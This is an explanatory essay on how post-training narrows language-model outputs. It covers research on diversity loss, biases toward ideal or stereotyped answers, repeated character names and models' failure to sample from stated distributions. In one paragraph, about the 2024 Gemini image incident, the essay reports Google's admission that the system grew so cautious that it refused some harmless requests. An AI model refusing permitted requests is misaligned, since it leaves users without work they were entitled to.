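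A later post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. That model did not settle on 97, and across several prompts the base model was not consistently more varied than the trained ones. Janus had also found that in a story about a lawyer hired by an AI system, text-davinci-002 kept making the narrator walk out almost immediately. At a low temperature, the older base model davinci did the same in six of the first ten attempts. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 from a different base model, code-davinci-002, which weakens any comparison with davinci.

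The follow-up measured how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next token, and another commenter raised a good objection. A model could end every story with a wedding party yet still spread its probability over each next token as evenly as other models do. A measure of single tokens would miss this repetition, though any reader would notice it. The post's author had also tried embeddings, but gave up on them because they showed large distances between similar texts.

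Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues studied this more systematically in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024). According to Skobelev and colleagues, they found that RLHF made a model's summaries less varied by several measures of wording and meaning, both for repeated summaries of one text and across different texts. RLHF made no meaningful difference to variety on instruction following, so the effect of a training method can depend on the task.

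### Thirteen checkpoints of one model family

To separate the stages of training, researchers need a model whose makers released a checkpoint from every stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses Olmo 3, a model family with published weights and training data. The study tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters: the base model and 12 descendants in three lineages.

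The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. To train them, Olmo's makers fine-tuned the base model on about 2.3 million worked examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then applied preference training by DPO, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The Instruct models answer directly. To train these, the makers further fine-tuned the fine-tuned Think checkpoint on about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, then applied DPO and reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

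Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times at temperature 0.6. The 15 tasks included summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values, and most had 500 prompts. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning before measuring, so their figures compare only final answers. The table shows how much each stage raised or lowered embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks.

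| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training (DPO) | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Left at the end | 38 | 34 |

Preference training was not the main cause of the lost variety in either lineage of this family. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early loss in Think to training examples written by only two teacher models, and they think DPO removed little variety from Think because little was left. On two sets of mathematics problems and one programming task, DPO raised Think's variety slightly.

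The 38-point loss in Instruct is relative to the base model. The second round of fine-tuning started from the Think checkpoint, and variety rose during that round from 38% to 62% of the base level. The two columns are therefore not independent experiments, and they can't be used to estimate how much variety a base model would lose if engineers trained it on the broader examples from the start. The examples for Instruct also left out the written reasoning, so the two sets differed in more than the number of teachers.

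The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but in most respects they also changed much less. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they were right on 50 to 61% of single attempts, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Training that barely improves a model's answers may also do little to reduce their variety.

Karouzos and colleagues ran the base model at temperature 0.6 to match the other models, although its recommended setting is 1.0. In ordinary use, the gap in variety between the base model and the models trained from it would probably be wider.

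Stories show how far the measures can disagree.

| Measure, 16 stories per prompt | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Embedding distance | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Contradiction | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

Training more than tripled the variety of the stories as measured by counting word sequences, but removed more than 60% of it as measured by embeddings. Both results can be true, because a model can tell much the same story in different words each time. The base model's low word-sequence count may also come partly from stories that repeat themselves. The Vendi score uses the same embeddings, so it doesn't independently confirm the embedding result. The contradiction classifier compares two stories by matching first sentence with first sentence and second with second, and it is hard to say what a contradiction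 between two pieces of fiction means.

The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the narrower stories from the final Think and Instruct models to the base model's in just over 97% of comparisons, and the RL-Zero models' stories in about half. The judge is a trained model and may favor familiar text as the raters do, but a margin that large probably reflects a real difference in quality. Someone who wants one story is better off with a final model, but someone who asks it for 16 to choose from gets the equivalent of two or three different ones.

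On PRISM, a set of questions about contested values, embedding distance fell by 78% in both Think and Instruct. But the contradiction score stayed above 1 in Think (1.04) and dropped below 1 in Instruct (0.95). On balance, Think's answers still contradicted one another, though in similar language, while Instruct's did not. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the contradictions in Think reflect different viewpoints or incoherence.

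They also had the Think models answer directly, to test whether writing out the reasoning made their answers alike. They report that variety did not recover on any task, which fits most of their figures but not those for summaries. Embedding distance doubled for summaries of Reddit posts, from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and roughly doubled for summaries of two sets of news articles. The summaries also got worse. The judge preferred the Reddit summaries to human-written references 13% of the time, down from 38%. On the other 12 tasks the gains in variety were small or absent, so most of the narrowing persists without the reasoning.

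### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones

When a model stops making many different mistakes, its answers become less varied, but users lose nothing of value. To find out how much of the lost variety was mistakes, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers and measured embedding distance among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. If the distance among correct answers falls nearly as much as the distance among all answers, the model has lost good alternatives, but if it hardly falls, the model has mostly lost errors.

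The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model on four of the tasks. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, is the fall in variety among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers.

| Task | All answers | Right answers only | Share of the loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about format (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
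| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues themselves report shares of 83% for the format instructions, 57 to 64% for mathematics and less than 10% for HumanEval. These lead to the same conclusions. For MBPP, they report 38% as the share due to losing good alternatives, but their figures imply that it is the share due to removing wrong answers.

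The HumanEval result is weaker evidence than the others. The method needs at least two correct answers to a prompt, and the base model was correct on only 1.6% of single attempts at HumanEval. The base model's figure of 0.123 must therefore come from the few problems it could solve, which were presumably easy, whereas the Instruct figure covers nearly all the problems.

Most of a model's overall variety can also come from wrong answers. One RL-Zero model, with extra training on programming, solved HumanEval problems in 66% of attempts. The embedding distance between all its answers was 0.44, slightly above the base model's, but between its correct answers it was only 0.07, below Instruct's 0.09.

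Variety among answers is useful when software can collect several and pick the most common. On GSM8K, voting among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. It raised Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%, because Think was usually right already and its 16 answers were nearly the same. But voting selects a misconception when that is the most common answer. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting lowered the accuracy of every model, including the base model with its varied answers.

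### Different models, similar answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested how much more variety a user would get by switching to another company's model. The researchers collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, taken from real chatbot conversations, from more than 70 models, and they report 25 of those models in detail. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from a Chinese and an American company, both used the words "sleek, without compromising" to describe a line of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page word for word, though that is less surprising because one company makes both. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training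 data, or that some may have learned from text written by other models, but they couldn't establish the cause.

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Answers to unrelated requests have similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues give that range only to illustrate the scale, since two answers to the same request will naturally have more in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sought a fairer comparison by using pairs of answers that respond to the same request with clearly different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after allowing for the shared request. Neither team collected human answers, so it is unknown whether 50 people would have given more varied ones.

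The best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. When Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions, they saw one large group about time as a river and a smaller one about time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%, less often than sculptors or pickpockets. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared, 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% mentioned weaving, so the answers were, if anything, more alike than the plot suggested.

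The number of different answers in such a set depends heavily on how they are counted. Three methods for grouping embeddings gave anywhere from 4 to 44 groups for the original team's answers. Schaeffer and colleagues applied the Vendi score's entropy formula to the labels for their own answers and got an effective number of 6.2 different metaphors. The figure fell to 1.9 when they left out 132 answers, mostly from five models, that offered the user several metaphors to choose from. By most measures, a model that always gives the same list of five metaphors is completely repetitive, but a person who reads that list once sees more of the alternatives than someone who gets only the river metaphor.

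Time was also a favorable example for showing a lack of variety. Schaeffer and colleagues chose 12 topics in advance, including love, travel and food, and answers from a single model varied least when the topic was time.

### Models that vary too much

The metaphor studies have no human baseline, but surveys and collections of human-written programs provide one. Skobelev and colleagues compared programs written by people with programs written by four small instruction-tuned models. Even after that tuning, the two Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, while the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones.

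Skobelev and colleagues also worked out why imperfect training can leave a model with either too little variety or too much. Suppose 90% of people give answer A and 10% give answer B. Two people chosen at random will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that always says A is too narrow, because it matches itself 100% of the time. If a model has not yet learned the preference and says A and B equally often, it matches itself only 50% of the time, which is too varied. Random differences between training runs tend to make models too narrow. If half the runs end at 100-0 and the other half at 80-20, the average is 90-10, but a model from one of these runs will match itself 84% of the time on average.

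The gap between the model's matching rate (how often two of its answers to the same question agree) and people's provably can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the human distribution and the model's. With a divergence of 0.01, for example, the gap is at most 10 percentage points. A model that has learned the human distribution closely must therefore have about the right amount of variety. But a model can have the right amount of variety without having learned the human distribution. If people say A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, their answers match 82% of the time. A model that says B 90% of the time and A 10% of the time has the same matching rate, even though most of its answers are ones people seldom give.

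### Losing the ability to take another side

Most of these experiments measure a model's default, or what it does when the prompt doesn't hint at which answer the user wants. A narrow default does less harm if the user can ask for something else and get it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) call the narrowing of the default "default collapse" and the ability to follow a request for another perspective "steerability". They tested whether training that causes default collapse also damages steerability.

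Each of their questions describes an everyday decision with two reasonable options, which stand for opposite ends of one of six cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each end of each value, they fine-tuned a copy each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on multiple-choice questions whose marked answers always favored that end. They then tested the models on new questions, including some about work and family, two subjects they had excluded from training.

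Early in the first pass through the training questions, the models already chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With further training, they began to choose it even when a prompt described the opposite value and told them to answer by it. Steerability also declined with DPO and RLHF, and it declined more with a weaker KL penalty. The decline came later when the models answered in their own words instead of picking an option, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

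A model might fail in this way because it can't tell which option fits the requested value, or because it can tell but doesn't comply. Dierking and colleagues separated these explanations by asking the models to identify which option expressed a given value. On most questions where steering failed, the model also couldn't identify the right option. It identified the right option but didn't comply on only a small share of them.

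These experiments show that deliberately training a model strongly toward one view can damage its ability to express the opposite view, but they don't show how much of this damage deployed assistants have, because companies train assistants toward many goals at once.

### Putting variety back

In Olmo 3, the second round of fine-tuning used broader training examples and raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base level. Preference training and reinforcement learning then reduced it to 34%. Restoring variety may also have lowered accuracy. Single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92% to 73% in the second round, though the new examples also taught the model to answer without written reasoning, which could explain much of the drop. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing examples from many different teachers, but they expect this to slow the loss of variety rather than raise its final level.

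Fine-tuning on real human answers worked better where such answers existed. Skobelev and colleagues trained their four models on responses to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group, and the model picked one of the listed options. After roughly 3,000 examples, the median matching rate of every model on every survey was within 10% of the human rate. Fine-tuning on human-written programs also moved all four models closer to the human level, including the two that had been too varied.

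Fine-tuning on too little data can reduce variety. One model started close to the human level of variety on the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, but early in fine-tuning its answers matched each other 2.22 times as often as people's did. It later recovered. The main difficulty with the method is collecting human answers. Thousands of people have answered the same survey questions, but no comparable sample exists for most requests to an assistant.

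Dierking and colleagues restored steerability in Llama-3.1 models that had almost completely lost the ability to follow the opposing value. They fine-tuned the models on questions that only asked which option expressed which value. After a small number of updates, the models recognized the right option and followed instructions on over 90% of new questions, though some of that gain may come from the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt. The models largely kept their one-sided default, so the repair helps only users who know to ask for another view.

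To change the default itself, Dierking and colleagues add a second penalty to preference training, which grows as the mix of perspectives in the model's answers departs from a target the developer has chosen. At the optimum, the share of each perspective s is

p(s) ∝ p₀(s)^(1−a) × q(s)^a

where p₀ is the share that ordinary preference training would produce, q is the target, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the strength of the penalty. If ordinary training would give 98-2, the target is 50-50 and a is 0.5, the result is 87.5 to 12.5. The penalty changes only how often each perspective appears. If all the answers from one perspective were nearly identical before, they will still be nearly identical.

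One language model decides which prompts the target applies to, and another rates where each answer falls between the two opposing views. Reliably estimating the share of each view for a single prompt would take many samples, so the software pools the ratings across all relevant prompts. In two preliminary tests with a version of Llama 3, the mix of views on one value moved closer to the target while the model was learning to favor one side of another value. With pooling, however, a model could meet a 50-50 target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest, so everyone who asked the same question would still get the same view.

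## Whether the favored answer shows the common, the ideal or the stereotyped case

When a model gives nearly everyone the same answer, we can't learn what that answer depicts by counting the repeats. The atlas makers' distinctions are more useful, because each kind of picture is wrong in a different way. A model that gives the most common case will match the largest part of the real population and leave out the rest. A model that gives an ideal will differ from the real average in whichever direction people consider better. A model may also give a stereotype, which exaggerates whatever sets a group apart from others.

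Many examples can't show whether a model favors the common, the ideal or the stereotyped case. Most nurses are women, so a story about a female nurse fits both the common case and the stereotype. When Rios-Sialer specified that the nurse was a woman, Claude 3.5 Haiku's love stories were much like those it wrote when no gender was given. This shows that the model writes about a female nurse by default, but not why. Better tests use examples in which the three cases differ.

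### Numbers that lean toward the ideal

People mix the common with the ideal when they judge what is normal. In a 2017 study, the psychologists Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe asked people what amount of various things, such as hours of television in a day, was average, ideal or normal. The normal amount tended to fall between the average and the ideal. Bear and Knobe concluded that our sense of the normal depends partly on how things are and partly on how they ought to be.

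Bear and other colleagues found a similar mixture in 2020 when they asked people for the number that came to mind. For phone checks in a day, that number was 16.6, between what people thought was the average (28.6) and the ideal (7.7). For books read in a year, it was 8.5, between an average of 7.2 and an ideal of 17.4.

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, tested whether language models do the same. They invented a hobby called "glubbing" so that GPT-4 could know about it only from the prompt. The prompt listed the glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15, and gave each person a grade from A+ to D-. In one version, doctors recommended glubbing, and more hours earned better grades. In another, doctors warned against it, and fewer hours earned better grades. In a control version,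 hours near the mean earned the best grades. The researchers asked GPT-4 to pick a sample number of hours. They also asked it for the average, and ran each version 100 times.

| What earned the best grades | Average stated by GPT-4 | Mean of the numbers it picked |
|---|---|---|
| More hours | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Fewer hours | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Hours near the mean | 45.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4 gave the correct average each time, so it hadn't misread the list. Its picks still moved toward the values with good grades, by 8.5 hours when fewer hours were better and by less than 2 hours when more were better.

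The prompt's wording probably doesn't explain the whole shift. Someone who has just read a doctor's advice and is told to pick a number "to represent glubbing hours" might well offer a sensible amount. But the shift remained when Sivaprasad and colleagues asked GPT-4 for one person's hours and told it to make sure the number followed the distribution. The picks averaged 47.8 when more was better and 42.9 when less was better. Warning the model not to go higher or lower than was likely didn't remove the shift, and having a model check the picks didn't help either. The checker tended to rate higher picks as more plausible when more was better, and lower picks as more plausible when less was better.

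The researchers then asked GPT-4 about 500 real quantities, such as sugary drinks per week and the share of schoolchildren who are bullied. They used separate prompts to ask for the average, the ideal, and the number without specifying either. For 444 of the quantities, the prompts worked and the average differed from the ideal. In 304 of those (68%), the answer to that third prompt fell on the ideal side of the average, compared with about half expected by chance.

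This result is much weaker evidence that the model favors an ideal than the glubbing experiment, because most real quantities aren't spread evenly around their average. Of the seven clinic patients whose mean wait was 30 minutes, five waited less than that. If the ideal wait is zero, a model that picked a patient at random would pick one on the ideal side of the mean 71% of the time. The same is true of parking tickets, swearing and anything else that most people do a little and a few people do a lot, as long as less is better. Less was usually better in the 36 questions that Sivaprasad and colleagues took from the human research, where GPT-4's ideal was below its average for 30 of them.

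So on the real quantities, GPT-4 may often have given the common case, not the ideal one. Looking separately at quantities where more is better would test this, because a common case should fall below the average and an ideal above it, as people's answers did for books. The glubbing hours came from a symmetrical curve, so skew can't explain the shift there.

Sivaprasad and colleagues ran the same test on several models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The table shows how often the plain answer fell on the ideal side.

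| Model | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 73% | 78% |

Most of the lean was there before anyone rated an answer, so raters' taste for familiar text can't be the main cause, although assistant training did add 3 to 11 percentage points. One plausible source is the training text, since people write more about how much one should sleep or drink than about how much a given person does.

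In the researchers' most worrying example, they told GPT-4 to act as a doctor and say how many weeks a patient with four listed symptoms would need to recover. In 26 of 35 cases, its answer fell on the ideal side of its own stated average, which usually meant a faster recovery. The researchers warn that this could endanger patients, and it could if a hospital used such numbers to plan discharges. But recovery times are often skewed by a few patients who take far longer than the rest, in which case most patients recover faster than the mean. The researchers also compared GPT-4's answers only with its own averages, not with real recovery times, so we can't say whether the answers were too short.

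They also conclude that models' ideals differ from people's, which is the least convincing part of the work. Their evidence is that, across the 36 borrowed questions, the correlation between how far GPT-4's answers moved toward the ideal and how far people's answers did was about zero. But this compares the sizes of the shifts, not the ideals themselves, and on many questions GPT-4 and people agree about the direction. Both, for example, consider more sleep and fewer phone checks, parking tickets and cheated exams ideal. GPT-4's plain answers to those questions also look faulty. All but four are between 2 and 6, whatever the question, including answers that people eat 3.7 calories a day and cheat on their taxes by $2.88.

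*A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the researchers' own web summary, advises users to treat a model's samples as "opinions with a moral tilt". That seems right for numbers presented with praise or warnings, like the glubbing hours. For other samples, the evidence is compatible with a more ordinary explanation. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024. Larger ones tended to lean more, which is a reason to repeat the test on current models rather than assume the lean has gone away.

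### The distinctive in place of the common

In a 2016 paper called *Stereotypes*, the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues gave a definition that makes stereotypes measurable. A trait is representative of a group to the extent that it is more frequent there than elsewhere:

representativeness = share of the group with the trait / share of everyone else with the trait

People who think of a group, they argue, recall its most representative traits too easily and so overestimate how many members have them. One of their examples is the idea that Irish people have red hair. Suppose hair color is distributed like this:

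| Hair | In the group | Everyone else | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| Fair | 30% | 19% | 1.6 |
| Dark | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |

Red hair is ten times as common in the group as outside it, yet 90% of the group don't have it. Dark hair is the group's most common color but its least representative. "Representative" here means nearly the opposite of what it meant for Hunter, who wanted a body that resembled the others.

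The table also suggests a test, which is to count the red-haired characters when a model writes a hundred people from this group. If the model matched the actual proportion, about ten would have red hair. If it narrowed toward the most common case, almost none would. If forty did, the model would be stereotyping, but its characters would be more varied than the narrowed set, so a measure of variety alone would score them higher.

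Travis Zack and colleagues published a test of this kind in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024. They repeatedly asked GPT-4 to write teaching cases for a range of diseases, then compared the race and sex of the invented patients with estimates of who has each disease in the United States, and found that they did not match. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, GPT-4 wrote mostly about Black women. Black Americans and women do get sarcoidosis more often than other people, but GPT-4 greatly exaggerated the difference.

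A group can have a higher rate of a disease and still be a minority of the patients. Suppose a disease is three times as common among Black Americans as among everyone else, and Black Americans are 13% of the population. They would then make up about 31% of patients (0.39 / (0.39 + 0.87)). A model that always gave the most common case would never describe a Black patient, and one that matched the statistics would describe one about three times in ten. A model that describes a Black patient nearly every time overrepresents them, as if a higher rate meant a majority.

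Bordalo and colleagues were describing human memory, and GPT-4 may have produced the same result in a different way. Medical schools and examiners have long used a young Black woman as a clue to sarcoidosis. A model that had read many such cases could reproduce them faithfully, without exaggerating them further. The patient it invented would then be typical of textbook cases but not of the patients hospitals see. Examiners use the clue to help students recognize the disease, much as field guides show every marking to help readers identify a species. But a doctor who has learned the disease only from such cases may be slow to suspect it in a white man.

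Zack and colleagues also gave GPT-4 cases to diagnose and changed only the patient's race or sex. The model was more likely to list possible diagnoses that fit a stereotype. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, keeping the medical details fixed and varying the social description of the patient. When the patient was described as gay, bisexual or transgender, the models recommended a mental health assessment roughly six to seven times as often as doctors thought necessary. The models were making recommendations rather than describing patients, but a model that recommends a psychiatric check because of one word is assuming other things about the patient.

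A model can also get a group wrong by making its members too much alike. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson distinguish this from inaccuracy in a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Some researchers and companies use language models in place of survey participants, telling the model to answer as, say, a blind person or a Black woman. Wang and colleagues compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They found that the models sometimes sounded more like outsiders imagining the group than like its members, which they call misportrayal, and that the models' answers varied less than the members' did, which they call flattening.

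They trace the first problem to the training text. Authors seldom state their identity while writing about something else, so a passage containing the words "blind person" is often about blind people and written by someone who can see. The second problem comes from training that favors likely answers. Changing the prompts and the sampling reduced both problems but didn't remove them. Fixing one wouldn't fix the other, since a model could give a hundred different descriptions of blindness that all reflect outsiders' ideas of it.

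### Characters who look like individuals

Models keep producing the same characters even in fiction, where they give the hero particular details such as a name, a job, a scar and a late wife.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German, each with a plot based on five pictograms. When the prompt gave no instructions about names, a model's most common name went to more than a fifth of its named characters on average. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the top five names in all four languages. Two characters drawn at random from the same model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time, the rate expected if the model chose evenly among about 14 names.

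These aren't common names. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most frequent names in the stories was among the five most popular in the civil register. In French, Leo topped both lists, but it was the name of 16.6% of characters and only 0.7% of births. Only about half of the characters in the English stories had a first name that appeared in the US register.

Human writing is a fairer comparison than a register of names, since novelists don't draw their characters' names from a register either. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) found that "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent in stories by Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, as in human text. That ratio reflects how rarely people write "Elara" as much as how often the model does, and the baseline for single words was general text, not only fiction. Still, the result rules out that the model is repeating the most common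 name in what it has read.

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) partly traces the origin of one pattern. When a prompt gives them little direction, current models use a small stock of names, places and jobs, including a lighthouse keeper named Elias. The name is uncommon in literature and on the web. Hamilton and Mimno searched Olmo 3's published training data for 11 such telltale words. Of the 78,958 stories the model saw in post-training, about 3,053 contained at least one. These make up just under 4% of the stories and less than one in a million of all its training documents, yet the stories Olmo 3 writes resemble them far more than those shares would suggest.

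The lighthouse keeper is not the common case even in the stories used to train the model. Hamilton and Mimno leave open why those stories have so much influence. They suggest that safety training may favor the most harmless examples, and a solitary man tending a lamp is a very harmless hero. If they are right, Elias is a kind of ideal, chosen because he is inoffensive. This is consistent with the formulas for preference training, in which a small advantage in reward can turn a rare answer into the usual one.

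Forbidding a model's favorite names doesn't make it use more of the names real people have. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave each model a list of its 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them, new favorites emerged. Gemma 3 27B went from Tiber to Hemlock, and Qwen 3.6 35B went from Elara to Zog. The share of English characters with names from the register fell from 52% to 20%. Llama 3.3 70B had seldom named anyone before, but with the list it wrote about 78 characters named Zorvath and 73 named Zephyrine. Telling the models to avoid clichéd names, without giving them a list, made no significant difference.

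Asking for several sets of names at once worked much better. In the researchers' own method, the model first writes the story with blanks for the names, then uses verbalized sampling to propose five sets with a probability for each. Drawing one set according to those probabilities cut the chance that two characters share a name by 89% on average. In the strictest version, software also rejects any set containing a name already given to at least 2% of characters, either in the model's earlier stories or in the current batch. This raised the reduction to 95% and lowered the chance of a shared name to 0.4%. The strict version used 3.3 times as much text per story and requires a record of other stories, which no single user has. It also changed little except the names. When the researchers left out the pictograms, the stories converged whatever the characters were called.

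A character with an unusual name may still be the same stock figure. But even if a model invented a different person every time, none of them would be a specimen in the atlas makers' sense. Cruveilhier did not decide the age of Esther Benoit, the laundress in his atlas, or what he would find when he opened her body. Surprising details in her case were therefore evidence about the world. They could contradict his theories, and any two features found together in her showed that such a combination was possible. An invented patient's age and symptoms come from what is probable in text, and they appear together only because the combination reads well, so a surprising detail shows at most what the model can write.

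The detail still makes the case seem real to readers. "A patient with a cough" is clearly a type, but "Marisol, 34, a baker who has coughed since March" sounds like someone a doctor met, even though each added detail makes the description fit fewer real patients. Wandelaar drew so well that an eighteenth-century reader could take a corrected skeleton for a real one, and a model achieves the same effect by adding a name and a month.

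### Variety where the request left no room for it

In February 2024, Google's Gemini assistant had the opposite problem. When users asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, some of the results showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for the founders of the United States and for popes produced similar results. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people within weeks of introducing it.

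Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in a company blog post. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players may not want them all to look alike, but it had not allowed for "cases that should clearly not show a range". He said the system had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

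Google's original aim of showing a range of people was reasonable. Image generators had a record of showing every doctor as one kind of person and every cleaner as another, and football players are of many kinds. Two sorts of request failed. The founders of the United States were particular men whose portraits survive, so there is no range of appearances to show. German soldiers of 1943 were a class of millions, and pictures of them can vary a great deal in age, build, rank and exhaustion. Race hardly varied among them, but Google's tuning varied it because race varies among people in general. The range shown has to match the range found in the thing requested. Grashey's wanted posters of odd but healthy bones would have been useless if he had filled the gaps with bones from other animals.

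Even for football players, someone has to choose which range to show. Equal numbers of each group, the proportions among professional players and the proportions in the user's country would give three different sets of pictures. If a company chooses equal numbers of men and women for a profession that is 90% male, it is depicting how the profession might ideally look, as Albinus did with the skeleton. That can be a good choice for an advertisement or a children's book, but a reader who thinks the pictures show the actual proportions will overestimate the share of women in the profession.

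### A type without a preface

The comparison with atlases describes what an answer depicts better than it explains how the answer came about. Albinus told his readers that he had corrected the drawing, so those who disagreed knew what they were disagreeing with. The name Elias emerged from billions of documents, a few thousand stories and a training method that enlarges small advantages, and no one can give the reasons for it. A user can ask the model why it chose the name, but the reply will be more probable text, not the record of a decision.

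A model also mixes different kinds of picture. Albinus's plates were all ideals and Hunter's were all portraits, so a reader who understood one of either anatomist's plates could interpret the rest. A model's reply about a patient might combine a stereotyped background, a recovery time that leans toward the ideal, the set of symptoms that really is most common, and an invented name. Each part needs a different correction, and the reader can't tell from the reply which part is which.

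The plates were also public. Every owner of the atlas had the same drawing of a skeleton, and an anatomist in London could write to one in Leiden about the length of its arms. A chat user sees one story, and nothing in it suggests that thousands of other people have received stories about the same lighthouse keeper. Mozo Quesada and colleagues needed more than 44,000 stories to measure the repetition.

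Atlas makers were not always so open. Sobotta never told his readers whether his mosaics were ideals or typical cases. Companies sometimes make the choice deliberately, as Google did when it tuned Gemini to show a range of people. That worked badly for images of soldiers and popes, but Google could identify the decision, explain it and withdraw it. When the type merely emerges from training, a student who asks for a patient with sarcoidosis gets a name, an age and a cough, but nothing like an atlas's preface to explain whether the case is common, ideal or stereotyped.

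## Why models can describe a range of answers but not draw from it

If an assistant gives a student one example patient without explanation, the student can then ask how patients with the disease vary and how common each kind is. The answer may be much better than the single example suggests, because a model can describe a distribution well even if it draws from it badly.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested the two skills with simple requests. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls. It returned 42 in 78% of them, and 85 of the 100 numbers never came up. For numbers from 1 to 10, it returned 7 in 97% of calls. When the researchers told it not to pick 42, it avoided 42 but returned 37 in 52% of calls.

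They then told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. Sampling at those rates would give B about 60 times in 200 calls, but the model never said B. When they swapped the percentages, it said B all 200 times. So the instruction affected its answer, but it gave the more probable option every time. In another test, it was supposed to say 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. It avoided the excluded numbers, but said 1 every time.

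Yet when the researchers asked GPT-4o to describe the 70-30 distribution in one reply, it gave 0.70 and 0.30.

### The size of the gap

Jang and colleagues measure error by total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q over the same answers, it is

TV(P, Q) = ½ × the sum over all answers x of |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 when the two match and 1 when they have no answers in common. If the target is 70% A and 30% B and a model always says A, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3), or 0.3.

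The experiment tested ten prompts on five target distributions. Eight of the prompts asked for one answer per call. Some of these included a report of how skewed GPT-4o's earlier answers had been, 20 well-mixed examples, or an explicit mention of mode collapse. The average distance from the target ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 across the eight. The other two prompts asked for a description, either a list of 20 answers or a probability for each answer, and both had an average distance of 0.03. Ordinary software made 200 draws from the stated probabilities, and 200 draws from the exact target probabilities would have been off by about the same amount.

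The comparison favors description because the prompt stated the distribution, so the model could describe it by repeating the prompt. A harder test would ask about a distribution that the prompt doesn't state, as a later experiment on public opinion does.

One of the eight failed prompts used a standard method for drawing an answer at random. It told GPT-4o to think of a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. GPT-4o applied this rule correctly every time, but the numbers it produced were all between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

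### A description can be the same every time

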